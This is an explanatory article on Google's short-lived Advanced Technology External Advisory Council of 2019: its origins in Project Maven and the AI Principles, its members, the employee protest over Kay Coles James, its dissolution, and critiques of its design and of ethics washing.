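# Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and its collapse in 2019

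## What the council was and why Google created it

The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) was a group of eight outsiders whom Google picked to advise it on difficult questions about artificial intelligence. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, on 4 April, after employees protested against the choice of one member. The council never met, according to The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019).

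### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The council grew out of a dispute over military work. In September 2017 Google signed a contract with the US Defense Department for Project Maven, a programme to analyse drone footage with AI. The contract was part of a push by Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The technology site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, and by mid-May a number of employees had resigned over it (Gray, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, 2018). Thousands of others signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and adopt a policy renouncing such uses of the company's technology.

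Management resisted at first, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Then on 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Fortune reported that it was due to expire in March 2019, while *Reports: Google won't renew Pentagon contract to use AI* (2018) gave the end of 2019. The March date is more likely, because the second report also described an 18-month deal, and eighteen months from September 2017 is March 2019.

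The petitioners' other demand, for a policy, got an answer the same month. In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google set seven objectives for its AI work. Applications should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, respect privacy in their design and meet high scientific standards. The seventh objective was that Google would make its technology available for uses that accord with the other six. Google also named four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

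- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people
- technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Work for the armed forces would go on in other areas, among them cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

Much in these rules, which Google called "concrete standards", depends on who applies them. The first exclusion, for example, still allowed Google to go ahead with a risky technology if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It is unclear whether the second exclusion, on weapons, covers software that picks out objects in drone footage, so someone would have had to rule even on Maven, which had started the argument. The rules do not mention face recognition. Deciding whether a given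 use of it amounts to surveillance that violates accepted norms takes judgement, and in 2018 the norms themselves were in dispute.

### Google's internal review

By December 2018 Google had a procedure for making these judgements, which it described in *Google AI Principles updates, six months in*. A "responsible innovation team" of social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers and others assessed each project first. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed technical and product knowledge. The most difficult cases, including any that affected several products, went to a council of senior executives. For every product or deal, the reviewers considered the best and worst possible outcomes and how serious, widespread and likely each would be. They had completed more than 100 reviews, and most projects had passed.

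Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) calls the executives' group the Advanced Technology Review Council and describes it as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. Its name is confusingly close to that of the external council, but its powers were very different, since the executives set policy for the company and could keep a product off the market. The Star's headline about a board "with actual power" probably refers to this committee.

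The executives had used that power in 2018 on face recognition. Google Cloud's reviewers had proposed not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition API, a service that outside developers could build into their own software for whatever purpose they chose. The executives agreed to hold it back until Google had worked through "important technology and policy questions", and advised the cloud team to concentrate on narrower products. The team later went back to the executives for approval of one such product, a tightly restricted tool for recognising celebrities, and then released it.

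An example from Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) better shows how an ordinary review went. Google researchers had written a paper on a speech synthesis system that could adapt to a new setting with far less data than earlier systems needed. It could help people who had lost their voices to illness or surgery, but it could also help someone fake a particular person's voice or get past a voice-activated lock. The reviewers allowed publication because they reasoned that arbitrary recordings from the internet would not be good enough to train the system, and that listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. But Google decided not to release the voice models or the code for building them from arbitrary data.

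By the time of that report, Google had reviewed hundreds of projects. It described three, all of which went ahead in some form. Google chose these examples, so they help explain the reviewers' reasoning but provide little evidence of how often they refused projects.

All these reviewers worked inside the company. Outside experts had come in mainly as lecturers. By December 2018, Google had held eight sessions of an AI ethics series, with eleven speakers. In its post that month, Google promised to add an external advisory group of experts from several disciplines that would "complement the internal governance and processes".

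Meanwhile, it was becoming harder for Google to settle questions about face recognition internally. In January 2019 a coalition of civil rights organisations wrote to Pichai and to Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2019). The coalition welcomed Google's statement that it would not sell a facial recognition product until it had addressed the technology's dangers. The statement left open who would decide whether the dangers had been addressed, and under the existing procedure Google's executives made that decision.

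### The announcement

Walker presented the council on 26 March 2019 at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference and in a blog post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Walker wrote that the council would complement Google's internal structure and consider some of the "most complex challenges" that arose under the AI Principles. The two examples given were facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, which is a concern because a system trained on data can treat some groups of people worse than others. The Japan Times (2019) pointed out that the two overlap, because face recognition software had prompted concerns about racial bias.

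The members would serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions, which The Japan Times said was due at the end of the year, and it encouraged members to share generally useful lessons in their own work. They would represent themselves, not their employers. The council's recommendations were meant for Google, for other companies, and for researchers working in areas such as facial recognition.

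On stage, Walker described a fairly open brief. He said the council was there to "question our assumptions" and that Google wanted to meet the members and "see what agenda they want to set", according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. In his post, Walker did not commit Google to following the council's advice or replying to it, and he did not say what internal information the members would see.

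Much of the press called the council an ethics board, and the University of Bath announced that the council would offer Google guidance on "the ethical use of artificial intelligence". Joanna Bryson, a council member and computer scientist who taught at Bath, later objected to the label. She thought Google had wanted people who together knew about as many different things as possible, and that not every member needed to know about ethics or about machine learning.

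### The eight members

Five of the eight members were academics. The details below come from the biographies that Google (2019) released with the announcement, and positions are as of March 2019.

Alessandro Acquisti was a professor of information technology and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. He studied the economics of privacy, particularly how people decide what to disclose about themselves on social networks, and directed a laboratory that ran experiments on the subject.

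Bubacarr Bah, an applied mathematician, held a research chair in mathematics, specialising in data science, at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa. Bah was also an assistant professor at Stellenbosch University and had earlier taught in secondary schools in The Gambia.

De Kai, a computer scientist, was a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and was also affiliated with the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. He specialised in natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers. He had done early work on machine translation, and Google credited the centre he founded in Hong Kong with the first translation service on the web.

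Joanna Bryson, an associate professor at Bath with degrees in psychology and AI, had worked on AI ethics on and off since 1996 and helped write the *Principles of Robotics* that the UK research councils issued in 2010. She had also advised the Red Cross on autonomous weapons and several European bodies on AI regulation.

Luciano Floridi was professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford, where he directed the Digital Ethics Lab. He also chaired the data ethics group of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. He was the only one of the eight council members whose main academic subject was ethics.

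The other three came from business and public policy. Dyan Gibbens was chief executive of Trumbull, which worked on automation and data for the energy and defence industries. Gibbens had trained at the US Air Force Academy, managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk surveillance drone, and started a foundation for "human-centered AI" and digital ethics in 2018. The AI Principles had grown out of a revolt over drone footage, so a drone specialist with defence customers was a provocative choice, and this appointment also drew criticism.

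William J. Burns was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. He had spent 33 years in the US Foreign Service, including three as ambassador to Russia, and had risen to deputy secretary of state. President Biden later made him head of the CIA.

Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and had worked in government under George H. W. Bush, George W. Bush and a governor of Virginia, George Allen. In their petition, employees called for her removal. Google's full biography of James lists "traditional American values" among the principles on which Heritage bases its policies. The short version in Walker's post omits that item but includes the others (free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom and national defence). Neither version mentions any work on technology, and nor do the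 biographies of Burns, which deal entirely with diplomacy.

### How Google chose them, and the meeting it planned

Walker's post gave no reasons for these eight beyond a wish for "diverse perspectives". What is known of the selection criteria comes from one of the people selected. In April 2019 Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, set down four factors that Google staff had described:

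- The members should know things that Google did not know or do in-house.
- They should be diverse across broad spectrums, though Google did not intend any of them to represent a particular class of people.
- They should be very likely to be forceful, clear and critical, and to say exactly what they thought whatever the implications.
- They should nevertheless be able to sit at a table and listen, change their minds when they learned something new, and treat the others with enough respect that everyone got a hearing.

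This account is second-hand, and Bryson, who regretted the council's end, seems to have gathered at least part of it from Google staff after the collapse. But it fits the membership. A company that wanted outspoken people from outside its culture, and did not ask whom they represented, could well have chosen both Floridi and James. After speaking to the members she did not know, or to people who worked in their fields, Bryson concluded that Google had put together exactly the council it wanted.

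The members had little chance to judge the list. Bryson wrote that an email "finally revealed" the other names, but admitted she had been too busy to look them up when it came. She began making enquiries only after the row broke out on social media. Floridi had not known in advance who the others would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019).

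Google planned to have the council "stress test" an internally drafted policy on face recognition at its first meeting, and had set aside an entire day for this. Bryson reckoned that was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from each member, which puts the whole commitment at about four days a year. Google had thus chosen the subject and written the text for the first meeting, leaving the members to criticize it, although Walker had spoken of letting the council set the agenda. There is no sign that the exercise was for show, and the Google staff Bryson spoke to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what face recognition could do.

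Bryson had a question ready about the draft's scope. A policy confined to faces would not cover software that learns about individuals from their posture, the sound of their speech and laughter, or the way they use a pen on a tablet. Time was short when Bryson talked to Google about what the council might have achieved, and she did not ask the question.

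## The dispute over the members and the end of the council

### Nine days

Google announced the council on 26 March, and employees were soon arguing about its membership on internal message boards. Most of the anger was about Kay Coles James. Staff called her "intolerant" and Google's decision "horribly negligent or outright malicious", according to The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*. They pointed to a recent tweet in which James had complained that "powerful nations" were pushing "the radical redefining of sex". Some colleagues defended the appointment because they thought it would bring more views into the discussion of AI or was politically shrewd.

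On Saturday 30 March Alessandro Acquisti, the privacy researcher, tweeted that he would not take up his place. He wrote that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but did not believe this was "the right forum" for that work. Many people assumed that he had left because of James. That may well be right, but the tweet named no colleague, and he declined to comment further, according to Kowitt (2019), in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. (Kowitt dates the tweet to the Sunday, but most other reports give the Saturday.)

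On the morning of Monday 1 April, a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published the petition, an open letter on Medium asking Google to remove James. By 5:30 that afternoon, Eastern time, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). By the end of Tuesday, the organisers counted more than 1,600 employee signatures. On Thursday 4 April, a Google spokesperson said the company was dissolving the council, a decision first reported in Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

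Reports of the number of signatures differ mainly because it was rising by the hour and because some journalists counted only employees, while others included the academics and campaigners who had signed in support. Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* reported that, on the day the council ended, the organisers claimed signatures from over 2,300 employees and over 300 outsiders. The Register put the number of staff who signed at almost 2,500, and James later wrote of more than 2,500 signatures. These higher figures probably include late signatures from employees, rather than combining the organisers' two groups, which would give more than 2,600. In July a Google vice president, Karan Bhatia, told a Senate hearing that 2,500 was around 2% of the company's employees, though nobody had surveyed the rest.

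### How many members left

Reports differed on how many members resigned. Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019) said "other members" were quitting in protest, although the passage it quoted from the petition mentioned only one professor. Futurism wrote that "other panelists started to resign". But AFP's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) mentioned a single resignation, and Vox named only Acquisti.

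Better evidence for further departures comes from Bhatia's testimony. *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel* (del Guidice, 2019) quotes him telling senators that "a number of members of the committee other than Ms. James" had decided to withdraw. The article appeared in the Daily Signal, which had ties to the Heritage Foundation at the time, but it quotes Bhatia at length and there is no obvious reason to doubt the wording. Bhatia did not name the members, and Acquisti's is the only confirmed departure. Joanna Bryson and Luciano Floridi had both said publicly that they would stay, and James wanted to serve, so anyone else who withdrew would have been Bubacarr Bah, William Burns, De Kai or Dyan Gibbens. No known report says that any of them did.

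### The case against James, and the replies

James answered the petition in a Washington Post article on 11 April. Klon Kitchen, who worked on technology policy at Heritage, replied in the Washington Examiner on 24 April. Google had ended the council before either article appeared.

The petitioners began by arguing that AI's potential harms "follow historical patterns of discrimination and exclusion" (quoted by the news site Common Dreams, 2019). Some of their examples were failures, such as systems that do not recognise trans people, "hear" higher voices badly or fail to "see" women of colour. Others were uses that could do harm even if the technology worked as intended, such as police surveillance, the profiling of immigrants or automated weapons. An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI does not fail for "rich white men working at tech companies", but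 for the people whom Heritage's policies already harmed.

Kitchen accepted much of this. In Heritage Foundation's *If Google Had Listened to a Conservative* (2019), he wrote that nobody should use AI to "degrade or illegally discriminate against anyone", and he named policing and criminal sentencing as areas where the interests of minorities needed attention. The word "illegally" matters because James opposed the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. Heritage and the petitioners could agree that AI should not discriminate illegally while disagreeing about what the law should forbid.

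The petitioners next argued that a seat on the council conferred legitimacy. By appointing James, they wrote, Google "elevates and endorses her views" and implies that hers is "a valid perspective worthy of inclusion in its decision making". Kitchen answered that James would have presented positions shared by more than 100 million people, and that a discussion of AI ethics without them was "needlessly and unwisely constrained". James took the invitation as a sign that Google wanted to treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly, which reassured her because of reports that the company suppressed conservative voices in its search results.

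"Endorses" is too strong. Google had said that members would speak for themselves, and it could hardly have endorsed both James and Floridi. But by inviting someone, Google did show the public that it considered them worth consulting, and that was enough for the petitioners' purpose. Kitchen's figure does not really answer the petitioners' objection. It describes conservatives in general, who do not all share James's views on trans people, and the popularity of an opinion does not show that it would help a company write a policy on face recognition. The figure is relevant, however, to whether the public would trust a council with no conservatives on it.

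The petitioners next described James's record as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and linked to several of her tweets, including some against the Equality Act. Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez’s New Role* reported her claim that the bill would "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males". Heritage had lobbied against protections like the bill's and recently hosted a panel of activists opposed to transgender rights, according to The Verge. It also took a hard line on immigration.

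James (2019) replied in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* that these labels were name-calling and "character assassination". She wrote that it was odd to be called a bigot as "a 69-year-old black woman who grew up fighting segregation". In 1961, at age twelve, she was one of about two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She said the employees' hostility reminded her of that time, and she affirmed her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family".

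This is a serious answer to the charge of personal hatred, but the article does not discuss the tweets or the Equality Act. James herself acknowledged that other members might see a contradiction between her policy views and her acceptance of everyone. Some of her critics also claimed more than their evidence showed. The employee who spoke to MIT Technology Review said that James "denies trans people exist". The quoted tweets show only that she opposed a legal protection and a change in how governments define sex, though that is still a good reason for a trans employee to object.

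The petitioners therefore concluded that Google should remove James and put "representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making". Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google engineer who signed the letter, told Kowitt that employees had been asking the company to involve marginalised people in its AI discussions and that it had done the opposite. James replied that the other members had lost the chance to question her, and that even without agreeing "they would have understood me better — and I, them".

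Kitchen argued that a conservative member would have defended work with the Defense Department, including Project Maven, and would have asked why a company with such scruples was expanding its AI research in China, whose government used new technology to monitor and oppress minorities. The question about China was a good one and close to the petitioners' concerns, since Google staff had protested against a censored search engine for China the year before. But it came from Kitchen, a technology specialist, rather than James. James's article contains almost nothing about AI, so it gives little idea of what she would have contributed.

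### Diversity of opinion and representation

According to the petitioners, the person who took credit for appointing James defended the choice as a way to ensure "diversity of thought". They called this "a weaponization of the language of diversity". Google used "diversity" to mean that the council would hear people with differing political and moral opinions, while the petitioners used it to mean having members who came from the communities that AI was most likely to harm or who answered to them.

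A council can often have both a range of opinion and representation of the people affected, because people who have lived different lives tend to hold different opinions. The two aims conflict when one of the opinions is about the standing of an affected group. Suppose the council had asked whether face recognition software should sort people into male and female at all. For a range of opinion, a company would want someone who thinks such sorting is harmless and someone who thinks it is not. For representation, it would want trans people, because the software would misclassify them, and it would have little reason to seat an opponent of their legal protection beside them. One Google employee wrote of James and Heritage, "They think that some of our colleagues either do not or should not exist." Anyone who read James's position that way would not have seen an offer of more discussion with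 her as neutral.

If belonging to an affected group were enough to represent it, James would have qualified, because she is a black woman and the petition lists women of colour among the people whom AI fails to "see". The petitioners must have meant people who would also argue for the group's interests, but then somebody has to decide what those interests are and who may speak for them. Google's staff had no special authority to decide this, since these communities had not elected them either.

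Two experts consulted for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* suggested ways to avoid the problem. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, proposed that Google pay communities to review its products during development, so that less would depend on the choice of a few individuals. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness suggested basing the council's work on international human rights law and excluding anyone with a record of discrimination or abuse. Gregory's rule would have allowed most conservatives to serve, but it would not have ended the argument over James, because the two sides disagreed about whether her record was discriminatory.

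### The objection to Gibbens

In a separate protest, some AI researchers called on Google to remove Dyan Gibbens because of her work on US military drones, according to *Google’s brand-new AI ethics council is already falling apart* (Galang, 2019), a summary of a Bloomberg report. The journalist Kelsey Piper also mentioned a petition against Gibbens in *Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, and noted that Gibbens and James were two of only three women on the council.

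Unlike the case against James, which was about her opinions, this objection was about Gibbens's business. Google's AI Principles ruled out weapons but allowed other work for armed forces, and someone who had managed military drones would be better able than a philosopher to judge borderline cases. But Gibbens also ran a company that sold to the defence industry, which gave her a commercial interest in judging them permissively. Google could have addressed this by having her recuse herself from military questions. That would have been harder with James, because the petitioners thought her views were relevant to almost everything the council would discuss.

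### Were the appointments meant to placate conservatives?

MIT Technology Review speculated, based on the timing, that Google might have created the council, and included James and Gibbens, to appease its right-wing critics. Sundar Pichai met President Trump at about the time of the announcement, and Trump tweeted afterwards that they had discussed "political fairness" and that Pichai was committed to the US military.

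A remark by Bryson gives the idea some support in James's case. Bryson said she had previously questioned Google about its right-leaning associations, and that the company had answered that it needed diversity "in order to be convincing to society broadly, e.g. the GOP", according to Tech.co's *Google Disbands AI Committee Before First Meeting*. An unnamed source told Axios that Google's reason for keeping James was that it wanted a range of voices and valued her free-market outlook. The two motives are compatible, since a company might sincerely want conservative advice and also hope that conservatives in Congress would notice. No similar evidence links Gibbens's appointment to party politics.

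### The other members

Floridi, who had at first said he was excited to join, made the sharpest criticism from inside the council. In a Facebook post quoted by Vox, he wrote that asking for James's advice was "a grave error" and that Google had misjudged what it means to have representative views. He hoped she would resign and said he had personally recommended that Google remove her. Yet he decided to stay. The Register reported that he thought the council was a good idea and promised to "double my efforts" in support of tolerance and "the voice of reason and knowledge". He wrote that resigning might become the only solution if he made no difference, but that he was not convinced he should do it "before even trying".

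Bryson also stayed, but her defence of the decision did not help Google. When someone on Twitter asked whether she was comfortable serving with James, she answered, "Believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people," but did not say whom she meant. She was unhappy with James's appointment, but told The Register that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions and that she would have tried to persuade James in meetings. She thought one could condemn agendas of hate and still think it slightly possible that including James was the least bad way to gain global influence on something important.

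Bah, Burns, De Kai and Gibbens seem to have stayed out of the public argument. Vox reported that members were swamped with demands to justify staying on the council. They had signed up for unpaid work of about four days a year. Some were now spending their time defending colleagues they had not chosen.

### Google's explanation and its alternatives

In a statement on 4 April, which it also placed at the top of Walker's original post, Google wrote that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and that this had become clear. The company said it was therefore "going back to the drawing board". It said it would continue to be responsible in its work on AI and would find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

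The statement does not mention James, the petition or Acquisti, and "the current environment" could refer to any of them. Google did not say whether it regarded the appointment as a mistake, what would happen to the face recognition policy that the council was about to examine, or when it would introduce the new ways of getting outside opinions.

Bhatia gave a fuller explanation on 16 July, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, questioned him at a hearing that the Senate Judiciary Committee listed as *Google and Censorship through Search Engines* (2019). Cruz suggested that Google had acted on the employees' recommendation. "No, Senator, we did not," Bhatia replied. He said that the council was no longer viable because of what was happening with its other members. The denial is correct in a narrow sense, since the petitioners had asked Google to remove James and it never did. But the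 members were under pressure largely because of the row over her appointment, so it is hard to believe that the protest had no part in the decision.

Instead of ending the council, Google could have kept James, as Axios' source said it had planned to. With Floridi and Bryson both willing to serve, the council might still have met, although more members could have left and the protest showed no sign of fading. Removing James would have satisfied the petitioners and Floridi, but it would also have confirmed what many conservatives already believed about Google. Ending the council had much of the same effect. James accused the company of giving in to "the mentality of a rage mob" and asked how it could now expect conservatives to defend it against anti-business policies from the left.

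The third possibility was to postpone the April meeting and choose the council again by a better process. Among the experts who spoke to MIT Technology Review, Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought the discussion might have gone differently if Google had explained its criteria for selecting members. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, called it "a huge mistake" not to tell the members who they would be working with. Both faults would have been easy to fix. However, Google would still have had to make a decision about James, and dissolving the council allowed it to avoid announcing one.

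The organisers celebrated by tweeting, "ATEAC is over, and we did this together," although they had asked only for one member's removal. Bryson, who had been waiting to see whether Google would stand by a difficult decision or correct it, was dismayed. She had found it "incredible" when people told her that the company would simply abandon the council.

### Meredith Whittaker's claim of retaliation

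The employees who had protested against James included Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher at Google and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, an outside research organisation. Common Dreams reported that when the council ended, Whittaker welcomed a movement for technology ethics that rejected "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". On 22 April she and a colleague, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them for organising staff, in an internal letter that ten other employees also signed. The letter reached Fortune, and *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) describes its contents.

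Whittaker wrote that after Google announced the council's end, managers told her that her role would change dramatically and that to stay at the company she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, both at Google and at AI Now. Stapleton said that Google demoted her after an earlier protest, the November 2018 walkout over sexual harassment, and reversed the demotion only when she hired a lawyer.

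Google denied the accusations. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company prohibits retaliation, investigates all allegations and regularly reassigns employees as its needs change, and that "there has been no retaliation here". The timing makes Whittaker's account somewhat plausible, but it does not show why Google wanted to change her job. She had also been active in wider employee organising, so even if Google did retaliate, the dispute over the council may not have been the reason.

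## What the council could and could not have done

The council would have met for about four days a year and had no power over Google's decisions. Several critics thought this would have made it ineffective whoever sat on it, but Joanna Bryson thought it would have done useful work.

### Five questions about the design

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five questions that a company should answer when it sets up such a board. The table gives answers for the council, mostly from Kent Walker's announcement and Bryson's later account.

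| Question | What is known | What Google did not say publicly |
|---|---|---|
| "What responsibilities should the board have?" | To consider difficult cases under the AI Principles, starting with a draft policy on face recognition | Who at Google would receive the advice, and whether members could insist on discussing a subject |
| "What should its legal structure be?" | Eight individuals whom Google chose and who spoke for themselves | Whether any charter or contract limited Google's power to close the council |
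| "Who should sit on the board?" | Eight unpaid members, serving until the end of 2019 | How Google could remove a member, and who would choose successors |
| "How should it make decisions and should its decisions be binding?" | Four meetings, a public report on the discussions, and advice only | Whether members would vote, and whether Google had to reply to them |
| "What resources does it need?" | About four days of each member's time, and sight of the draft policy | Whether members had a budget, staff or access to unreleased products |

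Of the responsibilities Schuett and colleagues discuss, interpreting a company's ethical principles is the closest to the council's. Google needed help with this. At the conference where Walker announced the council, Rashida Richardson, director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, pointed out how often the AI Principles rely on the word "appropriate" and asked who was defining it, according to Packt Hub. Walker said the council would help make such discussions more definite. But Schuett and colleagues argue that interpretation reduces risk more when the company has to follow it, and Google had not promised to follow the council's interpretations.

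The council's legal structure seems to have had two weaknesses. Its members were outsiders, and external boards usually depend on the company for information. Google could also disband it at will, as management usually can with internal boards, and closed it with a three-sentence statement. Meta, by contrast, set up a trust to run its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and funded the trust several years in advance.

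The council was also small, with eight members. Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues compare have between ten and twenty. People talk more easily in a small group, but one member's conflict of interest or departure matters more. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company remove members only for a serious reason, such as breaking a code of conduct, and never for the substance of their decisions. Google did not mention any such rule when employees demanded that it remove a council member.

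Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics research group at Cal Poly in California, complained to MIT Technology Review that the council had only one philosopher, which he compared to a council on AI law with only one lawyer. This is a little unfair to Bryson, who had worked on AI ethics for two decades, but Lin was counting people trained as ethicists, and she was not. The council may have needed a lawyer more than a second philosopher. A policy on face recognition has to deal with privacy and discrimination law, and none of the biographies Google published mentions legal training.

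The selection process may explain such gaps. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University wondered who inside Google had decided whom to invite, and thought a diverse group should make that decision. Ellen Pao of Project Include suggested replacing the people in charge of the selection. A formation committee would have given the job to people with the time and expertise to do it. Schuett and colleagues often recommend such a committee, and Meta used one to choose its board's first members.

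It is also unclear how freely members could have discussed their work publicly. The Verge's *The problem with AI ethics* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, as saying that they could only make suggestions and "can't talk about it with the public". That seems to conflict with Walker's invitation to share "generalizable learnings". Perhaps members could have discussed face recognition in general but not Google's plans for it. This matters because publicity is one of the few ways advisers can pressure a company.

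### Meetings and authority

Kelsey Piper, the harshest of the early critics, called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and argued that nobody could understand everything Google was doing in four meetings, let alone give nuanced guidance on it. Raicu thought the schedule was too slow to change the course of research or products. Software companies commonly use "agile" development, in which teams build and revise a product in short cycles, and she wanted ethical advice that could keep up.

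These objections would be decisive if Google had asked the council to oversee all its AI work. They are weaker against the task Bryson described, because eight well-prepared people can find many problems in one draft policy in a day. The ethics board at Axon, a police technology company, officially met only twice a year, but its members also had contact with the company between meetings, and it published two annual reports. For Google's council too, contact between meetings would probably have mattered more than a fifth or sixth meeting.

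The lack of pay is a smaller problem. Schuett and colleagues think unpaid service is reasonable for boards that take little time, and they warn that a company can use direct funding as leverage. Axon paid members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Similar pay would hardly have given Google's council more influence, though its members might have prepared more.

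The objection that the council lacked authority is harder to dismiss. Sam Gregory of Witness told MIT Technology Review that such a group must be able to "say no to projects". Richardson wanted ethics boards to have real oversight authority and to answer to the public. She argued that companies should disclose how they choose members and what the members are there to do, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a board gives ethical guidance or just approves what the company has already decided. Piper asked for less in Vox, where she proposed that a better board would publish specific recommendations and Google would say whether it had followed them and why.

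Jake Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, distinguished two meanings of "ethics", which helps to explain why Google offered none of this. One is the daily work of finding and reducing harm, such as testing for bias. The other is judging whether a product should exist at all. Metcalf thought companies were comfortable with the first and "terrified" of the second. The council could have helped with either, but only Google could have dropped a product.

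### The charge of ethics washing

The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* (2019) raised the charge of ethics washing as soon as Google announced the council. In *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, O'Brien and Lerman report that Ben Wagner, of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, uses the term for a superficial effort that is mostly a show for the public or lawmakers, often to avoid regulation. When researchers find that a technology does harm, the company can point to its board as proof that it is dealing with the problem, but it need not change anything because the board has no power.

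Amnesty International's *Ethical AI principles won't solve a human rights crisis* (2019) also accuses companies of using ethics to "lower the bar". Human rights standards already apply to them, and a company that writes its own principles can choose an easier test instead. The accusation only partly fits the council, because Google's AI Principles exclude technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights. However, Google would still have decided whether a product broke that rule.

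Piper wrote that Google would definitely use the council for PR, but that it was unclear whether Google would use it for internal guidance at all. Bryson disagreed. "I just don't think Google is that stupid," she told O'Brien and Lerman. She thought companies like Google were worried about liability and needed to show, to themselves as well as the public, that they had tried to build their products properly. That motive is consistent with both views, because a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to find real flaws and also a reason to be able to say that it consulted experts.

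Bryson's later account is better evidence for her side. A company that wanted only publicity had little reason to plan a full day of criticism of a draft policy that Walker's announcement did not mention. But Google's remark to her about convincing Republicans suggests that reputation was at least part of the purpose.

If the council had met, the most useful evidence would have been the face recognition policy before and after the meeting. If members had raised serious objections and Google had kept the text without giving reasons, that would have supported the charge, especially if Google had then told legislators that independent experts had reviewed the policy. Changes that cost Google money would have counted strongly against the charge. A continued refusal to sell general-purpose face recognition would have proved very little, because Google's executives had already decided in 2018 to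 hold that product back.

Companies can make it impossible for outsiders to check whether an ethics committee has influenced them. Microsoft said it had given up "significant sales" on the advice of Aether, its internal AI ethics committee, but never explained which customers or uses it had turned down, according to The Verge. If the statement is true, a committee can affect a company's business through advice alone, but outsiders have to take Microsoft's word for it. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought efforts like Google's were "a positive step rather than a fig leaf" but that the proof would be in how companies carried them out, and Google's council ended before it could provide that proof.

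### The case for advice without control

Most of the critics judged the council by whether it could hold Google to account. Bryson thought this was the wrong standard. She wrote that the council's job was "to think differently than Google" and to include people the company would never employ. It was not an ethics board, she wrote, and nobody had intended it to have executive control of Google.

Bryson argued for such a body because governments decide what is legal, but technology companies learn about new dangers first and have to act before legislation arrives. In her view, Google's internal policies therefore help protect the public from harmful AI, and a better policy on face recognition could protect a great many people. Outsiders with different training and experience could notice what Google's staff had missed. They needed to be well informed and blunt to do this, but they did not need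 a veto. Bryson expected "excellent, well-informed stress testing" and thought the members might even have reached a consensus that Google could act on.

Bryson's position is also stronger because a company is more likely to show an unfinished policy to people who cannot block it. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with binding powers, so the realistic choice may often be between weak outside review and none. Bryson assumed that the end of the council left Google with a policy that no such group had tested.

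This defence holds only if Google wanted to improve the policy even when improvement was expensive. Bryson acknowledged this on the day of the announcement, in a tweet reported by The Register: "I doubt I can secure anything against a $1T company." But she exaggerated when she wrote that everyone would be "less safe next month" because the council had not met. One day's discussion of a draft would not have changed Google's products that quickly, and Google could still have asked other people for advice.

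Her objection to the label is also only partly right. The council did not have the powers people expect of an ethics board, but Google called the AI Principles "an ethical charter" and wanted advice on the problems that arose under them. In the trade press, AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week* (2019) went further than Google had and described the council as "an independent watchdog". Google could have corrected that impression by publishing the council's terms, as Richardson recommended.

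### An illustration: the face recognition policy

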